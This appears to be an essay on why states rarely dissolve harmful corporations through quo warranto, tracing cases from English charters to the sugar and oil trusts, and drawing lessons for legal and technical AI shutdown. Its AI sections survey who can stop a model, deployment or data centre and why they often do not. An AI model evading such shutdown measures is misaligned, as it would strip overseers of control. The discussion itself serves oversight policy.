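# Why legal authority to dissolve harmful organizations is rarely used, and what that implies for AI shutdown

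## What it means to dissolve an organization or shut down an AI system

Dissolution ends an organization's legal existence. A company's owners can dissolve it, but in nearly every US state a court can also do so against their will. Usually the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, must first prove that the company abused the powers the state gave it. This lawsuit is traditionally called quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), and lawyers sometimes call the outcome the corporate death penalty. Hall (2026), in *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright*, cites a 1995 survey that found statutes allowing the revocation of corporate charters in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Yet attorneys general almost never use these statutes against a large company, whatever harm it has done, and Hall, who wants the states to revive the power, describes it as "almost universally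 abandoned".

There are exceptions, mostly small ones. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a page from an online law casebook, treats revocation as a rare remedy for organizations whose crimes are severe and continual. Its one recent example is Backpage, a classified-ad site that repeatedly ran ads for prostitution and child exploitation. In 2018, a Delaware judge cancelled the certificates of the companies behind the site.

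Legislators are writing laws that would let a government order an AI system switched off, and engineers are working on ways to make such an order effective. Neither effort settles whether anyone would give the order once hospitals, banks and offices relied on the system. States have held a comparable power to dissolve organizations for centuries, and how they have used it is some evidence of how people behave when they hold such a power.

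### What dissolution removes and what it leaves

A corporation is an organization that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own and run it. In California, it comes into being when it files its articles of incorporation, according to the California Attorney General's guide for nonprofits. It can then own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The state's grant of this status is called a charter. The *Model Corporate Charter Revocation Act*, a draft law from the campaign group Free Speech For People, identifies perpetual life and limited liability as two further benefits of a charter that ordinary citizens do not have. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts.

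Legal theorists disagree about what the state creates when it creates a corporation. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), in discussing legal personality for AI, describes the "fiction" and "concession" theories, which hold that a corporation exists only because a legislature willed it. The realist theory holds that a corporation acquires some reality of its own. On either view, the state grants legal personhood and can take it back. But the realists are right that a company's people, their ways of working together and the customers who want what they make do not need a certificate of incorporation to exist.

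About two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* provisions, a dissolved corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if the Court of Chancery (the state's business court) orders it. During that time it can finish lawsuits, sell property and pay debts, but it cannot carry on its old business. The court may put an outside manager, called a receiver, in charge. The company must also provide for claims that nobody has made yet but that will probably surface in the next five to ten years. Stockholders receive whatever is left.

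A dissolved corporation loses its legal personality, and owners who carry on the business without forming a new company lose their protection from its debts. A dissolved charity loses its tax exemption. The factories, patents and software go to buyers, the staff can work for those buyers, and demand for the product stays the same. Hall concedes that the owners may also start again under a new charter in another state (reincorporation).

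Most companies that cease to exist do so for reasons unrelated to harm. In Delaware, a board can propose dissolution and the holders of a majority of the shares can approve it without a judge. They can reverse the decision within three years under the Delaware Code's *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter*. States also dissolve companies automatically for failing to file paperwork. Bankruptcy deals with debts a company cannot pay, and the company may close or keep trading with smaller debts. Dissolution for harm differs because the company may be solvent, up to date with its filings and determined to continue. It can be dissolved only if a public official accuses it and a judge agrees.

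### How a state dissolves a corporation

California's statute for business corporations is a good one to follow through. Under California's *Corporations Code section 1801*, the attorney general can sue on any of four grounds:

- the corporation has seriously offended against the statutes that regulate corporations;
- it has fraudulently abused or usurped corporate powers;
- it has done something that the law makes a ground for forfeiture;
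- it has failed to pay a state business tax for five years.

Injury to the public is not on the list, so an attorney general who wanted to dissolve a company for poisoning a river would have to present the poisoning as an abuse of corporate powers or find a law that makes it a ground for forfeiture. The Delaware Code has a shorter test, "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, which leaves more to the judge. Some states have broader grounds for dissolving nonprofits. In Arkansas, according to the Urban Institute's collection of state statutes, a nonprofit can be dissolved for being a public nuisance or for violating state law.

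Only the attorney general can bring the California case, though a private citizen may file a complaint with that office. Most states have the same rule, but Hall found exceptions in Wisconsin, where a private person may sue if the attorney general refuses, and in Michigan, where a citizen may sue with the court's permission.

Some legislatures have tried to turn the power into a duty. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Corporate Charter, Vacation* (2023), the attorney general "shall" sue in every case of public interest where there is reason to believe the state can prove one of the statute's five grounds. But the attorney general judges what the public interest is and what the evidence will support, and so keeps some discretion over whether to sue. Delaware imposes a stricter duty in a narrow situation. If a corporation ignores a writ of mandamus (a court order to perform a legal duty) for 30 days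 and a party to the case reports this, the Delaware Code requires the attorney general to start quo warranto proceedings.

If a company could correct the fault by amending its articles or by some other corporate action, the California attorney general must give it written notice at least 30 days before suing. The attorney general can then sue only if the company does not begin to correct the fault in that time, or begins and then gives up. California's *Corporations Code section 6511*, the parallel law for nonprofits, has the same notice rule and extends the first ground to offences against the law on charitable organizations. The rule keeps correctable faults out of court because a company that wants to survive will usually fix them, and an attorney general who mainly wanted them fixed then has no reason to sue.

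An attorney general who wins in California may still not get a dissolution, because the court can instead order "such other or partial relief as it deems just and expedient". Courts elsewhere have used the same discretion. Hall describes a 1936 case in which Ohio wanted to expel an optical company, but the state's supreme court barred it only from practising optometry. This kind of judgment, called a partial ouster, forbids a corporation one activity and leaves the rest of its business alone. Oregon's courts did much the same to another optical company in 1947. But in 1988 the Ohio Supreme Court dissolved a corporation whose founding papers carried forged signatures, and held that a court had no discretion to refuse once the state had proved such a violation.

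If the judge orders dissolution, a receiver winds up the business, or the company's own board does so under the court's supervision. Section 284 of the Delaware Code allows the court to make fair orders about the company's affairs and assets and about the rights of its stockholders and creditors. It has no specific provision for customers who relied on the company or for finding someone to take over its work.

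### The parts of an AI system that someone can stop

An AI system has no charter, so there is no single thing for a court to revoke. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer produces by training. Copies of that file run on computers in data centres. The provider sells access to the model, and other businesses connect it to their own software. Someone can intervene at any of these points, with different results.

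| What stops | Who can stop it | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment, such as an agent in a single firm | The firm that uses it, or the provider by closing the firm's account | The same model for every other customer |
| A service, for all its users | The provider, by choice or on a government's order | The weights, so the service can return |
| A model version | The provider, by retiring it | Newer and older versions |
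| The stored weights | Whoever holds a copy, for that copy only | Other copies, models derived from them, and the knowledge of how to train another |
| A data centre | Its operator, its power supplier or the state | Copies of the model in other places |

The smallest of these stops is often the most practical. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that a model only produces output. When an AI agent sends an email, ordinary software with access to the email account sends it. Whoever controls that software can stop the emails by revoking its password or closing the account, even if the model keeps producing output.

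Providers have a wider range of measures. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four: slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring a model version with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. It found four vendors that offer part of this range. OpenAI, for instance, emails customers before retiring a model.

Regulators have occasionally targeted the model itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that an outsider cannot readily confirm the deletion, since copying weights is quick, and the agency had to rely on the company's sworn statement. A developer that has published its weights for anyone to download cannot recall them.

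*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system as fairly simple, technically, as long as the system runs only in data centres. If it has spread across personal computers, it is unclear whether any method would work, according to the paper, which suggests further research into options such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

Most of these measures are reversible. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system while someone keeps its weights and state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. Only deleting every copy of the weights is clearly a kill-switch. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes a test based on a legal entity (an "A-corp") that would surround an AI agent. Stopping one running copy would not count as shutdown while the entity persisted, but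 dissolving the entity would, even if some weights survived. Dissolution and AI shutdown would then be the same act. This definition is precise, but meeting it would not ensure safety, because a surviving copy could still do whatever made the system dangerous.

### Authority, ability and willingness

Deliberately shutting down any part of an AI system requires someone with the legal authority to order it and someone with the technical ability to carry it out. These people must also be willing to act and to accept the losses the shutdown will cause.

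All three were present, more or less, in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department invoked national-security authorities and issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the order but complied, and because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Access was fully back by July 1. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order came, so few customers can have built much around it, which made this a fairly easy test of willingness.

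Perez also tried to measure which of the conditions is usually missing, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models coded 1,400 incidents, of which 1,213 remained after screening. In 972 of those, nobody stopped the system. Perez attributes 506 of the 972 to a lack of legal authority and 126 to a lack of technology. In the other 340, about 35%, someone could have stopped the system but no one did. In the 241 cases where the system was stopped, built-in technical cut-offs stopped it in only 32, and companies, agencies and courts decided to stop it in the rest.

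The 340 are the closest thing to a count of unwillingness, but only a rough one, because some of the people who could have acted may not have known about the harm or thought of using the stop. Perez gives the example of a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to help, but none of them pressed the stop button, though anyone was allowed to.

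The count may also be too low. The two models' initial codings of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents, and some of the final codings are debatable. For example, Perez lists COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, among the cases where legal authority was missing. But in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge to its use in sentencing and let it continue, with cautions, so it seems more likely that the court could have stopped the system and decided not to.

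Corporations are a simpler case. Nearly every state has the authority to dissolve them, even if the grounds are narrow, so Alexander and Simon treat that authority as an existing off-switch. Using it requires little technical ability. A company cannot copy itself out of a judge's reach overnight, and in Delaware a court official records a dissolution by filing the decree with the Secretary of State, who notes it on the company's certificate. When a state leaves a seriously harmful company standing, then, much of the explanation must lie with the official who could have sued and the drawbacks that official expected dissolution to have.

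## Charter revocation from royal grants to the trusts, up to 1915

The writ of quo warranto began as a way for English kings to check who was exercising royal privileges and by whose permission. For example, the king could summon a lord who held his own court to show where he had got that power, which in theory belonged to the crown. Hall recounts that Edward I (reigned 1272–1307) used the writ to survey such privileges across the country. It fell out of use when the travelling courts that heard the cases disappeared. Henry VIII revived it in the 1500s and allowed only the attorney general to ask for it, which is where the American rule comes from.

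Many English towns were chartered corporations, and Charles II wanted to force new charters on them. In 1683 he won a judgment against the City of London, by far the largest city in Britain. The Court of King's Bench declared the city's right to be a corporation "seized into the king's hands". The city lost its legal right to govern itself, though its people and trade remained. Massachusetts lost its colonial charter in a similar action. Parliament reversed the London judgment in 1690, after a revolution had removed Charles's brother from the throne.

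The London case shows how a government can abuse the power to revoke charters. An old and complicated organization has probably broken some term of its charter, so an official who wants to punish it for other reasons can often find grounds. American states later gave the power to attorneys general instead of a king, but companies still accused them of suing for political reasons. Hall acknowledges that the risk of abuse remains an argument against reviving quo warranto.

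### Special charters and the Dartmouth College case

After the American Revolution, state legislatures granted each corporate charter by a separate act. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman, 2021) reports that most of the business corporations they chartered before 1800 built or ran canals, turnpikes, bridges and similar works. A charter often gave the company a monopoly, or the right to set tolls or take land, and in return the state expected it to provide the service. Charters listed a few specific purposes, and many also capped the company's capital and fixed the number of its directors. Anything the company did beyond its listed purposes was ultra vires ("beyond the powers"), and a court could declare it void. If the company abused or neglected its privileges altogether, the state could revoke the charter, which Pollman calls an imperfect remedy but a powerful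 last resort. States had few companies to watch; Hall puts the number of corporations established in the United States by 1800 at only about 300.

American courts accepted early on that a corporation could lose its charter for misconduct. In 1809 private parties asked the Massachusetts court to revoke an insurance company's charter, alleging that it had not collected money its shareholders owed on their shares and had insured larger risks than its charter allowed. In *Commonwealth v. Union Fire & Marine Insurance*, Chief Justice Parsons agreed that these would be grounds for forfeiture if the state proved them, but he refused to look into the facts because the state had not sued. He reasoned that the conditions in a charter are promises to the state, which may choose to overlook a breach. The discretion that attorneys general have today comes from this principle.

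Ten years later the US Supreme Court limited legislatures' power over charters. New Hampshire's legislature had tried to bring Dartmouth College, which held a royal charter of 1769, under state control. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. The charter reserved no right to revoke it. Hall describes the ruling as an attempt to suppress the states' power of quo warranto, which seems too strong, because the case concerned a legislature that rewrote a charter on its own initiative. A court that revokes a charter because the company broke its terms is enforcing the contract, and state courts continued to revoke charters on that ground.

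The ruling alarmed state legislators, some of whom saw it as an attack on state sovereignty. They responded by writing clauses into new charters, statutes and constitutions that allowed the state to amend or revoke a charter later. A company that accepted a charter on those terms had little basis to argue that revocation broke the contract. Many states also wrote quo warranto into law. Washington's constitution of 1889, for example, gave the state's courts the power to issue the writ.

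Codifying the power protected it but also set its limits. In 1920 the Supreme Court of North Dakota read that state's code as allowing the action only against holders of public office. Ohio's code set time limits that later mattered a great deal to Standard Oil.

During the nineteenth century the states gradually replaced special acts with general incorporation laws, under which anyone who filed the right papers could form a corporation. Pollman explains this mainly as a response to corruption, since legislators had been giving valuable privileges to their friends. The early general laws were still strict. Massachusetts required each corporation to have a single, specific purpose and for a time capped its capital at $1 million. So when large companies began to spread after the Civil War, an attorney general could still compare what a company did with a short list of what it was allowed to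 do.

### How often attorneys general sued

The best evidence on how often states used their power to revoke charters comes from *Litigating the "Public Interest" in the Gilded Age*, by the political scientist Nolette (2012). He searched the Lexis-Nexis database of state court decisions from 1865 to 1915 for cases that mentioned quo warranto and had the state or its attorney general as a party. Many were suits to remove people from public office, the writ's most common use throughout the period. After discarding these and opinions that mentioned quo warranto only in passing, he had about 400 cases against corporations.

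| Region | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest | 272 | 67.5% |
| Northeast | 60 | 14.9% |
| South | 40 | 9.9% |
| West | 31 | 7.7% |

Ohio had 62 cases, Missouri 59 and Illinois 41. Of the ten states that sued most often, only Pennsylvania and Texas were outside the Midwest. Nolette attributes this to geography and politics. Like much of the South and West, the Midwest had strong popular movements for regulating business, but it had more industry to regulate.

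The true number of suits was certainly higher, because the database holds only appellate decisions. It leaves out cases that the parties settled or did not appeal, including any in which the company gave in as soon as the attorney general sued.

The same gap may also exaggerate the Midwest's lead. In Ohio and Minnesota, an attorney general could start a quo warranto case in the state's supreme court, so the case entered the published reports without an appeal. The Illinois suit against the whisky trust started in a Cook County court and was reported because the company appealed to the Illinois Supreme Court, where it lost in *Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney* (1895). The count probably omits more suits from states where most began in lower courts.

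Nolette counted cases brought and does not report how many ended in dissolution. Some ended in a partial ouster, some in a fine and some in defeat for the state. His 400 cases over about fifty years average only about eight a year for the whole country. That is far more than today, but it does not suggest that companies often lost their charters.

Most of the offences were ordinary. Insurance companies sold kinds of insurance their charters did not mention. Road and canal companies collected tolls unlawfully. Other defendants had too little capital, failed to give the state information it required, or charged too much for loans or telephone service. Missouri sued an athletic club over the sale of alcohol, and Pennsylvania sued a water company that had not supplied clean water. A modern state would send most of these complaints to a regulator.

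### The suits against the trusts

The most famous cases were against the trusts, which were combinations of competing companies under one management. In the original form, which a Standard Oil lawyer devised in 1879, the shareholders of each company handed their shares to a group of trustees and received certificates in return. The trustees then ran all the companies together and could control output and prices. Nolette lists the main quo warranto suits against them:

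| State | Defendant | Suit began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | American Cotton Oil Trust | 1887 | Barred from doing business in the state |
| New York | North River Sugar Refining Company | 1888 | Dissolution |
| Illinois | Chicago Gas Trust Company | 1888 | Dissolution |
| California | American Sugar Refining Company | 1889 | Dissolution |
| Nebraska | Nebraska Distilling Company | 1890 | Dissolution |
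| Ohio | Standard Oil | 1890 | Barred from taking part in the trust |
| Illinois | United States School Furniture Company | 1894 | Dissolution |
| Illinois | Distilling and Cattle Feeding Company | 1895 | Dissolution |
| Missouri | Armour Packing Company | 1902 | Fines and costs |
| Colorado | American Smelting and Refining Company | 1902 | Dismissed on procedural grounds |

Six of the ten suits Nolette lists ended in dissolution. The early suits in Louisiana and Ohio did not, which contradicts his claim that attorneys general won the dissolution of the trust in all of their early cases. The word "dissolution" can also overstate a result, as it does in the New York case.

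The North River Sugar Refining Company was one of about twenty refiners that combined in 1887. *The Legality of Trust Combinations* describes the combination as covering every sugar refiner in New York State and nearly all in the rest of the country. A board of eleven men held the shares, chose the directors of each refinery and pooled the profits. North River stopped refining on the board's orders.

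In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.*, New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the company and won in the lower courts and the state's highest court. Judge Finch (1890), writing for the highest court, called the penalty "corporate death" and said the state had to prove both that the company had exceeded or abused its powers and that the abuse had harmed or threatened the public. A merely formal breach was not enough, and people with private grievances could bring their own lawsuits.

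The company's main defence was that it had done nothing. It argued that its shareholders had sold their shares, as any owner may, and that the corporation was a separate legal person with no part in the sale. Finch did not believe the sale was real. The supposed buyers had never signed the agreement, which described them as trustees and set out how they were to hold the shares. The company had also plainly taken part. In April 1887 its shareholders voted unanimously to join the combination, and that September its secretary signed the agreement. In November the shareholders voted to withdraw. Three weeks later they agreed to sell all the shares for $325,000 to an officer of another refinery in the combination, who passed them on to the board.

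Finch also rejected the defence in principle. He reasoned that if every shareholder and director acts together to change what a company does, the company has acted, even without a formal resolution. The state had granted the charter to living people for their benefit, and those people would bear the punishment if they lost it. The directors had also failed in their duty, because they could have refused to record the transfer of the shares but instead recorded it and let the board take over.

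In Finch's view, the company had abused its powers by giving up control of itself and by joining what amounted to a partnership of corporations. The law forbade such partnerships because the people running each company would have divided loyalties. New York allowed manufacturers to merge, but only into a single corporation that answered to the state and whose capital did not exceed the fair value of the businesses it absorbed. The sugar refiners had avoided both conditions and had issued certificates for about twice that value.

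Finch argued that a legislature grants charters for the public's benefit, so a company that gives away its independence harms the public by defeating the purpose of the grant, and that the harm is greater if the resulting combination dominates a whole industry. He admitted that one very rich man could lawfully have bought all the refineries. But he wrote that the state must tolerate what a free person does with his money, and need not create artificial persons to make such combinations easier. He left open whether the trust was an illegal monopoly.

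The judgment strongly affirmed the power to dissolve a corporation, but North River was easy to dissolve. Its refinery was already idle, so dissolving it took no sugar off the market. The judgment mattered because of what it implied for the other refiners in the combination, and they could keep refining while they found a new legal arrangement.

David Watson, Ohio's attorney general, asked the state's supreme court to revoke the charter of the Standard Oil Company of Ohio. The owners of 34,993 of its 35,000 shares had transferred them to nine trustees, whose main office was in New York. In *State v. Standard Oil Co.* (1892), Judge Minshall agreed with Watson about almost everything. He held that the shareholders' agreement was really the company's own act and that its object was a virtual monopoly, which was contrary to Ohio's policy. The company's defenders said that the trust had made oil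 better and cheaper. Minshall accepted that this might be true but thought it irrelevant, because a monopoly that has cut prices can raise them again.

Yet the company kept its charter. Ohio's code required the state to sue for forfeiture within five years of the offence. The trust agreement was in operation by 1882, but Watson did not sue until 1890. He argued that the state had learned of the agreement only in late 1889, but the court held that this made no difference. The code did give the state twenty years to challenge a company's use of a particular power, so the court ordered a partial ouster. The order barred Standard Oil of Ohio from making or carrying out the trust agreement, and specifically from paying dividends to the trustees or letting them vote on its directors, but it allowed the company to keep running its refineries.

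The trust responded by reorganizing. According to the Ohio tax case *McDonald v. Haggerty*, it wound up its affairs after the judgment and organized a corporation. *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter of journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil republished by the Observatory, refers to an "apparent dissolution".

### When courts dissolved a working business

Ohio dissolved the Capital City Dairy Company, which made and sold margarine in large quantities. The company obtained its charter in 1893, and the attorney general sued in April 1898. He alleged that it coloured its margarine to look like butter, sold it without proper labels and refused to give samples to a state inspector. He said it produced between 10,000 and 20,000 pounds a day. The company denied most of this in its written answer but offered no evidence in court.

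Capital City Dairy also argued that the state had chosen the wrong remedy and should instead prosecute and fine it, since breaking the margarine laws was a crime. Judge Spear (1900), in *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Capital City Dairy Co.*, replied that a small fine would not deter a rich company with a large business. Margarine was so much cheaper to produce than butter that the temptation to deceive customers was too great. The state's dairy and food commissioner had also reported that convictions were hard to get. Spear found the company's violations "persistent, defiant and flagrant". The court ended its corporate existence in Ohio and appointed trustees to wind up its business.

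The US Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1902. Justice White, who wrote the opinion, noted that the decision rested on all the violations together, so it did not establish that a single refusal to hand over a sample would justify dissolution. The company argued that winding it up impaired the contract in its charter, as Dartmouth College had successfully argued in its own case. White suggested that Ohio's law on quo warranto and winding up might be enough to defeat this argument, since it was already in force when the company was formed. He did not decide the point because the company had not raised it in the Ohio court.

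A year before that appeal ended, the Ohio court had gone further in a case against a savings company that issued illegal endowment certificates. The judges held that if a company's misuse of its privileges amounted to a public abuse, "the writ must issue regardless of intent". According to Hall, they revoked the company's charter. The ruling helps a state act against a harmful organization because the state can rely on the effect on the public instead of proving what people inside the company intended, which is often hard when the company is large.

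Other courts were more cautious. In 1889 Minnesota's attorney general tried to dissolve a machinery maker set up by some of the stockholders and creditors of a bankrupt manufacturer to salvage what they could. One of his objections was that it had issued shares in exchange for the bankrupt company's shares and debts. Judge Mitchell dismissed the case in *State ex rel. Clapp v. Minnesota Thresher Manufacturing Co.* He wrote that a state seeking forfeiture had to show either a substantial injury or threat to the public, or a breach so basic that it defeated the purpose of the charter. Ordinarily the wrong also had to be one that no other court proceeding could correct. Investors or creditors who had lost money could sue for themselves.

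By its own account, the company had sold $1.1 million worth of machinery since it started business. Mitchell added that dissolving it would cause new losses to the stockholders and creditors who had already lost money in the earlier bankruptcy. He gave this some weight, although his decision did not rest on it. Lawyers now call such losses collateral consequences, and a judge was already considering them when use of the power to dissolve companies was at its peak.

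The Ohio and Minnesota courts differed less than the results suggest. The Ohio judges agreed that other remedies were relevant, but they found that fines had not worked. Dissolution also posed less risk in Ohio, because customers could easily switch to butter or to honestly labelled margarine, which remained legal. The company's stockholders and workers still stood to lose.

### Why the power was usable

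Narrow charters made these cases fairly easy to prove. If a charter allowed a company to sell fire insurance, the attorney general had only to show that it was selling something else. The same reasoning worked against some of the trusts. A company chartered to make goods did not automatically have the power to buy shares in its competitors, and the Illinois suit against the Chicago Gas Trust relied on this argument. Nebraska, whose incorporation law allowed companies to carry on any lawful business, argued more broadly that a contract to restrain trade was unlawful. The attorney general did not have to quantify the damage in either kind of case, although courts such as New York's still expected the state to show some threat to the public.

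The states also had few other ways to control companies. Regulatory agencies did not exist or were weak, as the dairy and food commissioner's trouble getting convictions shows, and there was no federal antitrust law until the Sherman Act of 1890. States therefore used quo warranto for problems as different as bank interest and drinking water. For some kinds of harm, an attorney general could instead ask for an injunction against a public nuisance, which would stop one harmful practice and leave the company intact. Nolette found 106 nuisance cases against railroads between 1865 and 1915, of which the states won just over 60%. Attorneys general also brought quo warranto suits against railroads, but an injunction had the advantage of keeping the trains running.

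Nuisance law did not cover every kind of misconduct. In 1870 the attorney general of Massachusetts tried to use it against an ice company that had started selling lumber, kerosene and tobacco. The court rejected the claim because it saw no injury to the public. Nuisance law was also of little use against the trusts, which is one reason attorneys general turned to quo warranto.

Elections gave state attorneys general a motive to use their power to seek charter revocation. Voters in most states elected the attorney general separately from the governor, and every attorney general in Nolette's list of trust cases was elected this way. They could sue without permission from a governor or legislature friendly to business, and the public knew to press them for action. In 1888 the *New York Times* ran editorials urging New York's attorney general to act against the trusts, and the suit against the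 Chicago Gas Trust followed a request from a citizens' association. Labour groups, small producers and unhappy stockholders made similar requests elsewhere.

Suing a powerful company could still end a career. Mark Hanna, a leading Ohio Republican, warned Watson that the Standard Oil suit was a serious political mistake. Watson went ahead, saying he had no personal feeling against the company and was only enforcing the law. In 1899 Standard Oil campaigned successfully to stop the Republicans from renominating a later Ohio attorney general, the one who had sued the margarine company. Critics also accused attorneys general of using the power for party advantage. They said New York's suit against the sugar trust was meant to pressure Republicans in the legislature, and an official of the smelting company in Colorado said the attorney general there was courting Populist voters.

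Some attorneys general also declined to sue. The Massachusetts attorney general left the trusts alone despite newspaper criticism. The Kansas attorney general had the authority to sue Standard Oil, and the public wanted him to, but he settled instead, partly because he believed in free enterprise and partly because he did not want to punish a leading local industry. His reluctance may be the closest parallel in this period to the choice an official would face with an AI system on which the economy relied.

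Most of the companies in Nolette's examples were small or local, such as plank roads, water companies and mutual insurers. The people a dissolution would hurt mostly lived in the same state as the judge, who could appoint trustees to look after their claims. A road company could not move its road to another state, and the road would still be there after the company lost its charter. The trusts, by contrast, owned property in many states and could reorganize under the laws of whichever state suited them, including New Jersey from 1889.

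## Why charter revocation fell out of use after 1889

In January 1889 a New York court ordered the North River Sugar Refining Company to forfeit its charter for joining the sugar trust. *American Trade Trusts*, a cable from New York printed in a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the American press agreed the ruling was the "death blow" to such combinations. Two years later the refiners were running the same business as a single New Jersey corporation.

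Attorneys general kept suing after 1889. Six of the ten trust suits that Nolette lists began in 1890 or later, but his list ends in 1915, so it cannot show exactly when the power fell out of use. The sugar case shows one early reason for the decline, which is that a company could leave the state.

### How the sugar trust survived

New Jersey removed the legal obstacle that had brought down the Chicago Gas Trust. According to Hall, the state had already loosened its rules on directors in 1875, and in 1889 it allowed corporations to own shares in other corporations. One company could now buy control of every refinery in an industry, choose their directors and set their output, as the trustees had done without a state's permission.

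*Taxing Conditions*, a dissertation on the states' financial interest in corporate law, explains why manufacturers wanted common ownership. Competition was ruining them, and they could not stop it by agreement because, although all would gain from limiting production, each was tempted to undercut the rest. Common ownership removed that temptation.

The sugar refiners first tried to win in New York. The trial court had appointed a receiver for North River. While the company appealed, the receiver sought an injunction to stop the people who ran the trust from disposing of its property. Judge Ingraham noted in *Gray v. De Castro* (1889) that they denied any such plan. The state's highest court upheld the dissolution on 24 June 1890, eight days before the Sherman Act came into force.

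On 10 January 1891 Henry Havemeyer, the trust's president, incorporated the American Sugar Refining Company in New Jersey with $50 million in capital, according to Wikipedia's *American Sugar Refining Company*. The court had discharged the trust's receivers and its books were going back to "their old owners", according to a *New York Times* headline from the next day, cited in a later copy of the entry. The New York courts had ruled against the trust and put receivers over it, which seems a more pressing reason for the reorganization than the Sherman Act, the reason Wikipedia gives.

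The judgment ended North River's corporate existence and made it legally risky to run an industry through a board of trustees. The refineries kept operating under the same managers. The refiners had merged into a single corporation, as Judge Finch had said New York's law required, but under a New Jersey charter. Goldstein (2015), in *Sugar Trust*, points out that the business was technically a trust for only a few years, though newspapers kept using the name for decades.

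Customers may have gained more from a rival refiner than from the courts. In *Refined Sugar and the Sugar Trust*, the economist Frank Taussig found that refiners' margins were high for two years after the trust began in 1887. In 1889 the trust fell out with Claus Spreckels, a large Californian refiner, and a period of competition followed. The New Jersey company then bought the shares of four competing refineries in Philadelphia. In 1892 the U.S. Attorney for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania sued the company and Spreckels to undo the purchases.

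The federal government lost *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895), its case against the sugar monopoly. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the American Sugar Refining Company had a practical monopoly of sugar refining, but held that the Sherman Act covered monopolies of interstate trade and not of manufacture. By 1907, according to Wikipedia, the company owned or controlled 98% of the country's sugar-processing capacity.

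Standard Oil took longer to reach the same position. According to Thompson's *The Trust Movement*, John D. Rockefeller and his associates kept control of the main refineries after their trust ended and ran them much as one organization. In 1899 they merged the refineries into the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey. Thompson adds that the success of the two companies led other businessmen to look into combining.

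### Charters that left little to violate

New Jersey made money from its new law. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) describes how the state relaxed its rules in exchange for incorporation fees and franchise taxes from companies. The bargain was good for New Jersey because most of the customers who would pay a monopoly's prices lived in other states.

Other states soon copied the law, and Delaware eventually replaced New Jersey as the leading home for large companies. Historians disagree about why. The usual explanation, which *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) repeats, is that Governor Woodrow Wilson's antitrust reforms of 1913 tightened New Jersey's rules and drove companies out. In a paper discussed on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, the legal scholar Sarath Sanga dates the decline earlier, when New Jersey's rules were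 still loose, and attributes it to the states that had copied them. Under either explanation, a single state that wanted to bring back strict charters had little chance of success.

Delaware now depends on revenue from chartering companies. *Not Leaving for Las Vegas* (Macey 2025) puts that revenue at $1.3 billion in 2023 and cites an estimate by the state's chief justice, Collins Seitz, that chartering accounts directly or indirectly for about a third of state revenue. A Delaware attorney general who dissolved a large company for harm it had done elsewhere would risk driving other companies away.

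Only the state that grants a charter can revoke it. The attorney general of another state can at most bar the company from doing business there. Losing California or Texas would hurt a national company badly, but it would not dissolve it. About two thirds of the Fortune 500 are Delaware corporations, so the power to dissolve most of the country's largest companies belongs to the officials of one small state, which has a strong financial reason not to use it.

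Charters also changed. Butler (1985) describes the move from special charters to general incorporation as a rare case of legislators voluntarily giving up control over business. Under the laws that followed New Jersey's, founders could describe a company's purpose broadly enough to cover almost any lawful business. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* connects this change with a loss of interest in charters' contents.

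Broad charters took away the attorney general's easiest case, which was that a company was doing something its charter did not mention. If a charter allowed every lawful business, the attorney general had to prove that the company had broken the law or abused its powers, and usually that the breach was serious. This was still possible, as Nebraska had shown in its case against the distilling company, but it required more evidence and gave judges more room to choose a milder remedy.

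### Regulators took over much of the work

For some years after *E. C. Knight*, there was a gap in the control of large manufacturers. Hall infers from the decision that the justices expected the states to deal with such companies, using quo warranto among other powers. But the Supreme Court also struck down state measures that reached into interstate commerce, and New Jersey was the state with the power to dissolve the American Sugar Refining Company.

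States could still expel companies. Missouri brought quo warranto proceedings against Standard Oil of Indiana for suppressing competition, and in 1912 the Supreme Court rejected the company's objections. The Court held that a state could take away a company's right to do business and also prosecute it for the same conduct, because the first action was civil and the second criminal. Attorneys general therefore kept this power even after legislatures made the misconduct a crime.

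By then the federal government had its own remedy. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Sherman Act that split Standard Oil of New Jersey into more than thirty companies. The order covered the whole combination, wherever its companies were incorporated, and the refineries stayed open under separate management. Federal jurisdiction expanded further in the 1930s and 1940s, partly in response to the Great Depression, and Hall thinks the decline of quo warranto in the same period was connected to this expansion.

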